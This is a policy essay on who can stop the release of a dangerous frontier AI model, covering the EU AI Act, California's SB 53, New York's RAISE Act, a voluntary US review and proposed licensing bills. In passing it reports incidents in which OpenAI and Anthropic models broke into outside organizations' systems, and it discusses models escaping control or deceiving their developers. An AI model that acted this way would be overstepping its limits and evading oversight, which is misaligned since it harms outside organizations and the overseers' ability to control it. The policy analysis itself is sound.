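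Every signatory of the Code has to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic signed the Code, so it would still have to assess the cyberattack risk of a model like Kestrel for the EU.

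A signatory must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how the company decided to go ahead. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. Kestrel might therefore have been on sale for three weeks before any official read the full report.

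The Code's rules on responsibility come closest to the question of who decides. They separate four jobs and give an example of how a company could assign each.

| Job | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks that a part of the business creates | The heads of research and product |
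| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking on the risk owners | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Checking that the whole process works, and reporting to the overseers | The head of internal audit, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

In this example, the head of product at Kestrel's maker would be responsible for the dangers of selling Kestrel and could not leave them to the safety team. A company that gave the chief risk officer's job to its chief science officer, as Anthropic did with the job of responsible scaling officer in 2024, would not fit the example, though the Code allows other arrangements. Few of the developers that Stelling and colleagues studied had an executive dedicated to risk, so most companies had promised less than the example describes.

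None of the four jobs gives its holder a veto. A company's chief executive could release Kestrel even if all four people objected, provided the company could defend its conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

### How the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. If it had doubts about Kestrel, it would normally go through these steps:

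1. It could hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which is an organized discussion of the problem. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, it could request the company's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office could test Kestrel itself or bring in independent experts, either because the documents were not enough or because it wanted to investigate a systemic risk.
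4. Under Article 93, the Commission could request that the company reduce the risk, restrict Kestrel's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offered suitable safeguards during a dialogue, the Commission could make the offer binding instead.
5. Under Article 101, it could fine the company for breaking the rules or for refusing any of these requests.

The power in step 4 is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. A company that expected to earn much more from Kestrel than it could lose might still be tempted to refuse and fight in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

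The testing powers are stronger than the Act's brief wording suggests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging so the company cannot see which tests the officials ran. Evaluators with this access would not have to rely on the company's account of Kestrel.

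The same regulation contains the EU's nearest equivalent to a veto. Under its Article 5(3), the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market," before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

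The second condition limits this power a good deal. Officials would have to point to a breach, such as a failure to test Kestrel properly or do enough to reduce its risks. Their belief that Kestrel was too dangerous would not be enough. The duty to reduce risks is broad, so the Commission might find a breach in many disputed cases, but it would have to do so quickly and with whatever evidence it had.

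A company might also challenge the Commission's power to block a release by emergency order. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings about fines, and neither mentions blocking a release. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, and that an emergency order only lets it do so sooner. No court appears to have settled the question.

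An order would also cover only the European market. The company could still sell Kestrel in the United States, where an attacker could use it against a European hospital. In practice, losing the European market would give most companies a strong reason to fix the problem everywhere. But if a company published Kestrel's weights in another country, a European order could do little to stop people in the EU from getting them.

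The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation delayed some rules for high-risk uses of AI, banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* summarizes. The regulation did not change the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act.

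### What the EU has done with these powers

Developers' duties under these rules began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its enforcement powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before the duties began have more time to comply.

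The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to makers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

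Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone, restricted a model or used its emergency power. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and nobody yet knows how willing the Commission is to stop a release.

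The incidents also exposed a dispute about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports Regnier's reply that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official explained the position more narrowly, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to testing as such, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the European market.

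Article 55 of the Act supports the Commission, because it lists development among the sources of risk that a company must assess. But the duties fall on companies that provide models in the EU, and a company could argue that it does not yet "provide" a model it has never released. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties can apply when a company uses a model internally for work that is essential to a product or service it offers to others. The Act might therefore apply if Kestrel helped run the company's customer service before Kestrel's launch. If only the testers were using Kestrel, it would be much harder to argue that the Act applies.

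Enforcement also depends on staffing and politics. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. After US export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model. One EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. Ordering the withdrawal of a model that thousands of European businesses use would be a much harder decision than requesting documents.

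### What SB 53 requires in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law relies mainly on transparency. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that public safety will depend in part on the developers.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

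A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it handles "catastrophic risk." The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

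Under the last condition, an attack on a hospital could count if Kestrel carried it out on its own, but might not if a criminal chose the target and directed Kestrel at every step. The patients would be in the same danger either way, and helping human attackers is one of the main worries about a model with Kestrel's abilities.

Two of the topics the framework must cover concern who decides. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures it follows these procedures. The law does not require any particular arrangement for either, so a framework would comply whether it left every decision to the chief executive or gave the safety staff a veto.

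Once a company has published its answer, though, SB 53 requires the company to follow it. Suppose the framework said that Kestrel could not launch without the safety officer's signature. If the chief executive launched it anyway, the company would be breaking California law, whereas before SB 53 it would only have been breaking a promise. The law's most useful contribution to the question of who decides is that it lets a company make a voluntary check legally binding.

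It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Public embarrassment is probably the best protection against this, since a company that deleted its safety officer's veto would have to publish its reasons.

The developer must also publish a transparency report on the new model before or at the time of release. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. No official has to read the report before the release.

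Internal use gets more attention in California's law than in the EU's. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. It must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state could therefore learn that Kestrel was dangerous while only the company's engineers were using it.

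A developer has 15 days to notify the same office of a "critical safety incident." If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face might not qualify.

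Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. A fine that size would not change a chief executive's mind about Kestrel, but a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might.

SB 53 gives neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services the power to delay, restrict or recall a model. If the company disclosed in its transparency report that Kestrel had a 5 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and its framework allowed that risk, the state could not use SB 53 to stop the launch. The attorney general may have other ways to put pressure on a particular company, such as the agreement that governs OpenAI's restructuring.

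### Legal protection for employees who object

SB 53 may help safety officers more than it helps the state. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority to investigate.

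An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This makes it harder for a company to use a reorganization as a pretext for dismissing a safety officer who made a report.

Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous channel for reports, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly rule helps directors who would otherwise hear only from managers, but if Kestrel launches on Monday, a report may not reach them until after the release.

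SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who works on Kestrel's speed and happens to discover a danger, although California's general whistleblower law covers workers who report that their employer has broken the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger to a newspaper.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches they learned about through their work. In limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who speak publicly. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has its own online tool for these reports. It is less clear how much European law could help a safety officer who loses a job in San Francisco.

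### The stricter bills that did not survive

California nearly gave itself more power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. It did not require advance approval either, but the state could have gone to court over Kestrel before the launch, and a judge might have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

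Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size of models rather than the risks of their use. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

New York followed a similar path. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for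 later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but releases will not need its approval.

The provisions that would have let someone outside the company judge whether a model was too dangerous to release did not survive in either state. Supporters of disclosure can argue that judges and state officials were not ready to make that decision. Critics can answer that disclosure without a power to act leaves the decision with the company.

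### How the laws changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. The document is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of the longer safety framework it keeps for the EU.

The laws made OpenAI consider smaller disasters than its *Preparedness Framework* covers. The new document covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold close to California's. It also covers harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

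Following the Code, the document rules out releasing a model while the residual risk is too high. OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

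The document also adds the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited to OpenAI's governance. This subsidiary is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes." A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI will present material changes in the framework to the Irish board and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't promise to wait for either body's approval.

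The Irish board seems unlikely to stop a release. The document gives it oversight, which could mean little more than receiving reports, and under Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* the chief executive still decides. The directors might be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe, since their company would have to answer to the Commission for it. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so the Irish directors would be in a weaker position than the foundation's committee, which has a veto.

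OpenAI's response suggests what these laws can achieve. They led the company to write down its risk levels, cover dangers it might otherwise have left out, and name a legally responsible company in each jurisdiction, but they did not make it give the final decision to someone else.

### If Kestrel's maker overrides its safety officer

Suppose Kestrel's maker is a large developer in California that also sells in Europe and has signed the Code. Kestrel's training took more than 10^26 operations. The safety officer has written that the safeguards would not stop a skilled attacker, but the chief executive considers the risk acceptable and plans to launch on Monday. The table shows the company's obligations to each authority.

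| Stage | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission that Kestrel meets the computation threshold, assess its risks, and go ahead only if the company finds them acceptable | Review the risks in the way its published framework describes, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| At release | Give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version with the rest to follow within 15 business days | Publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments |
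| After release | Keep monitoring Kestrel, report serious incidents, and comply with any request to restrict or withdraw it | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The objection does not stop the launch under either law. If the company's own framework required the officer's consent, launching without it would violate SB 53, but the state could only seek a fine afterward.

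The officer could still report to the attorney general or the AI Office before Monday. A report to the attorney general would be protected if the officer reasonably believed that Kestrel posed a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to act on it in time. A report to the AI Office could be more useful. If it showed that the company had skipped an important test, the Commission would have initial evidence of a breach and could order the company to keep Kestrel off the European market. But the Commission would have to find the report, understand it and reach a decision over a weekend, which seems unlikely for an office that has never used the power. A warning three weeks earlier would have a much better chance of being acted on in time.

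Suppose attackers use Kestrel to shut down a hospital after the model's launch. Under the Code, a company has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission could then ask the company to restrict or withdraw Kestrel. In California, the company might not have to report the attack if people directed it and the damage stayed below the law's limits.

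SB 53 also limits how the company can describe the dispute. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they followed their frameworks. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the transparency report claimed that the safety staff had found Kestrel's safeguards adequate. But the company might be within the law if the report only left out the officer's objection, and the public might never learn of it.

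## The case for government approval before release

In Europe and California, Kestrel's maker can launch the model first and answer to officials afterward. Under a licensing law, the company would have to apply to a public agency and could not sell Kestrel until the agency approved it, even if the chief executive, safety staff and board all wanted to proceed.

### Why a company should need permission

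The argument starts with the fact that a company may not bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing a model would earn its maker $3 billion and save customers another $1 billion, but would also carry a 1 percent chance of attacks that do $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds the $4 billion in benefits. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A chief executive who knew the exact risk and acted honestly for the shareholders would therefore release the model. A public agency could weigh the full expected damage against the benefits.

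Companies also judge their own products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they select. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman, argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself." This is a slight exaggeration, because American carmakers certify their own cars. But the government writes the safety standards for cars, runs its own crash tests and can order recalls.

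A rule that binds every company would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Suppose Kestrel's maker and its main rival would each like three more months to improve their safeguards. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both launch. A law that made both wait would let them do that work without losing customers to each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their agreement is weak evidence that each company would accept a limit that also applied to its rivals, since it is easy to endorse a slowdown that may never happen.

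In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave three reasons why these models are hard to govern: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They called self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to make sure companies complied, and they considered licensing as one way to do this. Some of them worked at leading AI companies.

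Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to a license in September 2025. Their bill would have barred an advanced AI system from interstate commerce until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy program (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A year later, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent testing, but not for a license.

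### The voluntary federal review

The United States does not require approval, but since June 2026 the federal government has been examining some models before release. President Trump set up the review with Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities.
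2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, so the review itself cannot stop Kestrel's launch. The review also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at helping make biological weapons. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

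The administration finished the detailed rules for the review in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says the rules exempt open-source models. If so, the review excludes models that nobody can recall after release.

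The government has had more power in practice than the order gives it. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on June 30, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho). The models were offline for 19 days. OpenAI then limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) finds no legal basis for the informal review process, which it says rests on government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) was calling the process a "de facto" licensing system.

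### The companies' pledge at the White House

On September 29 Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed.

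The accord, which Trump called "morally binding," has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework," which he considered better than grading only their own (*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Even that description is generous, because a company that picks its own auditor can avoid a strict one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the text allows for the four steps to become law later.

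On December 3 the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But an auditor who found Kestrel's controls inadequate could only report this to the board committee, which could still let the launch go ahead.

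### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government a clear legal power to stop a release. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system for testing advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What a release requires | How the government could stop it |
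|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | By refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
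| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard | The government could block a dangerous model |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, is the only one of the three bills with a full licensing system. Under it, Kestrel would stay off the market unless officials approved it, while under the other two bills officials would have to act to keep it off. MONITOR would therefore put the burden of proof on the company, as NASA normally did with Thiokol before a shuttle launch.

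The SAFE AI Act would nevertheless reach further in some ways. It would cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as their public release, and would let the government limit how fast those models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the Act's weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, and Kestrel would probably be obsolete by then.

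The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and that version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." That standard would be hard to meet, because if Kestrel had a 2 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe within the next two years, the company could argue that the risk was not imminent. The July version would also have replaced parts of state law. Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

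Hashim and colleagues describe no deadline for approvals under MONITOR and no route of appeal under any of the three bills. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act without explaining what a company could do if it disagreed with a decision. A developer that cannot appeal is bound by one official's decision, and a review without a deadline can block a release indefinitely without anyone having to justify a ban.

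A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could launch anyway if the government missed its deadline.

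None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so any licensing law will need Trump's signature unless dozens of Republicans join the Democrats.

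### What drug and nuclear regulators have

Drug companies already face a veto like the one in the MONITOR Act. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must supply evidence that the drug is safe and works. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within ten months after a two-month initial check, or within six months if the drug could be a major improvement for a serious condition. If the agency misses its target, the company still cannot sell the drug until it is approved.

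A company that wants to test a new drug on people has to apply to the FDA and wait 30 days, after which it can start a small, supervised trial unless the agency has ordered a hold. It still needs the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug. An AI law could make the same distinction. If the regulator didn't object within 30 days, Kestrel's maker could offer the model to a hundred vetted security firms, but it would need explicit approval to sell Kestrel to everyone or publish its weights.

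Nuclear licensing is much slower. NuScale asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and reported spending more than $500 million on the application. The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. A review that long would amount to a ban on AI models, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about three months of GPT-5.6. But the NRC took less than two years to review NuScale's next design, a more powerful version of the first. An AI regulator could save time in the same way by focusing on what had changed since a developer's last model.

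The FDA and the NRC are large agencies. The FDA had more than 18,000 employees before the 2025 job cuts, although many worked on food and medical devices. The NRC has had nearly 3,000. Both agencies charge the companies they regulate, and the FDA's fee for reviewing a typical new drug that needs clinical data is more than $4 million.

An AI regulator could be much smaller, as an example with invented numbers suggests. If six developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took 15 specialists one month, the reviews would occupy 30 specialists full-time. But if four models arrived in the same month, the agency would need 60 specialists or have to delay some reviews. It would also need lawyers, computing power and, under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside every major developer, which suggests a staff in the hundreds. A fee of $4 million per model would raise $96 million a year,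 and developers of this size could easily afford it.

Unlike the FDA, an AI regulator would have no trusted way to measure what it regulates. A clinical trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, but no test of Kestrel can show how many hospitals attackers would shut down with its help. Legal definitions are also hard to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, there is still no agreed definition of such an incident. These problems are a good reason to let the regulator revise its tests often, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the company, which must rely on the same imperfect tests.

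### The public testers that exist now

The US government already has a small office that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026 to match Trump's preference for the word "superintelligence." El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that the office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent head since the last one resigned. Employing thirty specialists at $300,000 each would use $9 million of that annual budget.

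| Public body | Size | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISI's staff | By agreement with developers | None |
| US CAISSI, formerly CAISI | $10 million a year | By agreement with developers | None |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff for all its work | Can demand a model's weights and source code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules |

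The British institute shows what a well-funded body can do without legal power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to listen to them. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before export controls took it offline, and the results had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

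A bill to give the office a legal basis would also raise its funding to $20 million. That would help, but it is a fraction of the British institute's funding, and the British institute does not have to run a licensing system. Congress would need to provide the staff before the veto took effect, or companies would face delays because there were too few reviewers.

### The objections

Making a company care as much about strangers' losses as about its own is much harder than giving officials information about its models. Some opponents of government approval argue that companies should manage the risks themselves because they know their models best and can act fastest. Officials do start out knowing less, but a law can require a company to share its test results and give officials access to the model, as European law does.

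Trump objects that regulation would ruin the industry. On September 14 he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy," and he dismissed the idea that AI will destroy the world as a hoax. A 30-day review of a few models a year would not bankrupt a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and drug companies make large profits under a far slower system. But a license that took a year could do serious damage, which is a strong argument for deadlines.

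Huang's complaint was narrower. In December 2025 he told reporters that regulating AI state by state would bring the industry to a halt, but that a federal rule would be the wisest approach. A national license would meet part of his concern, but the three bills would not meet all of it because each would let states keep stricter laws.

Competition with China is a harder problem. The Blaze argues that a 30-day pause gives China more time to steal American technology and catch up. A month's delay would matter most if the two countries were nearly level and the government needed the new model for its own defense. But defenders could use Kestrel before it goes on sale. Under the voluntary review, the government and its trusted partners get a model first, and a license could work the same way. Research would not have to slow during the delay either. The objection is stronger against a rule that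 limited the growth of capabilities, which the SAFE AI Act would allow.

A license also does little about models published abroad. If a Chinese company releases the weights of a model as capable as Kestrel, American criminals can download it whatever Congress decides. Congress could restrict its use, and Gottheimer has proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from government devices, but that would not stop a criminal. The value of holding Kestrel back therefore depends on how far behind the foreign models are. With a six-month gap, a license gives hospitals and software companies up to six months to fix flaws in their systems using Kestrel before attackers have anything like it, but with a two-week gap, the delay is hardly worthwhile. A regulator should have to consider this and allow Kestrel's release when holding it back no longer protects anyone.

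Other critics fear that large companies would use licensing to keep out small ones. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, writing that it was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Few start-ups could afford an application like NuScale's, so the danger is real. Congress can reduce it by requiring licenses only from the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, had earned their operators at least $500 million the year before. But the revenue test would miss a dangerous model from a new company, or one that a company gave away. A test based on computing and capabilities would be safer. De Mooy adds that the computing used in training should be only a first screen, because later training can make a model much more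 capable without pushing it over the computing threshold.

Recent events best support the objection that a government could misuse a veto for political ends. A president with a licensing law could threaten to block a critic's most profitable product. In February 2026, after a dispute over the use of Anthropic's models in autonomous weapons and surveillance, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the White House's hostility to the company, Transformer reports. The export controls followed in June, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers.

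Supporters can reply that the government took Anthropic's models offline without a licensing law. A law could make such abuses harder by requiring officials to state their reasons and letting a court review them. Harris and Cho write that one court has already permanently blocked a key government designation against Anthropic on constitutional and procedural grounds, although an appeals court upheld another.

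According to De Mooy, a fair review would require the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, even if the tests stayed secret. The government would also have to give written reasons for each decision, allow an appeal to a different authority, and publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The current review offers none of this, and the administration has not explained how it chose the roughly 100 organizations with early access.

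The three bills in Congress would all place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A separate commission whose members serve fixed terms, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), would be more independent of the White House. But even that may not be enough, since Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025. An appeal to the courts is probably better protection, provided it is fast, because a company that wins its case a year later has still lost the market for its model.

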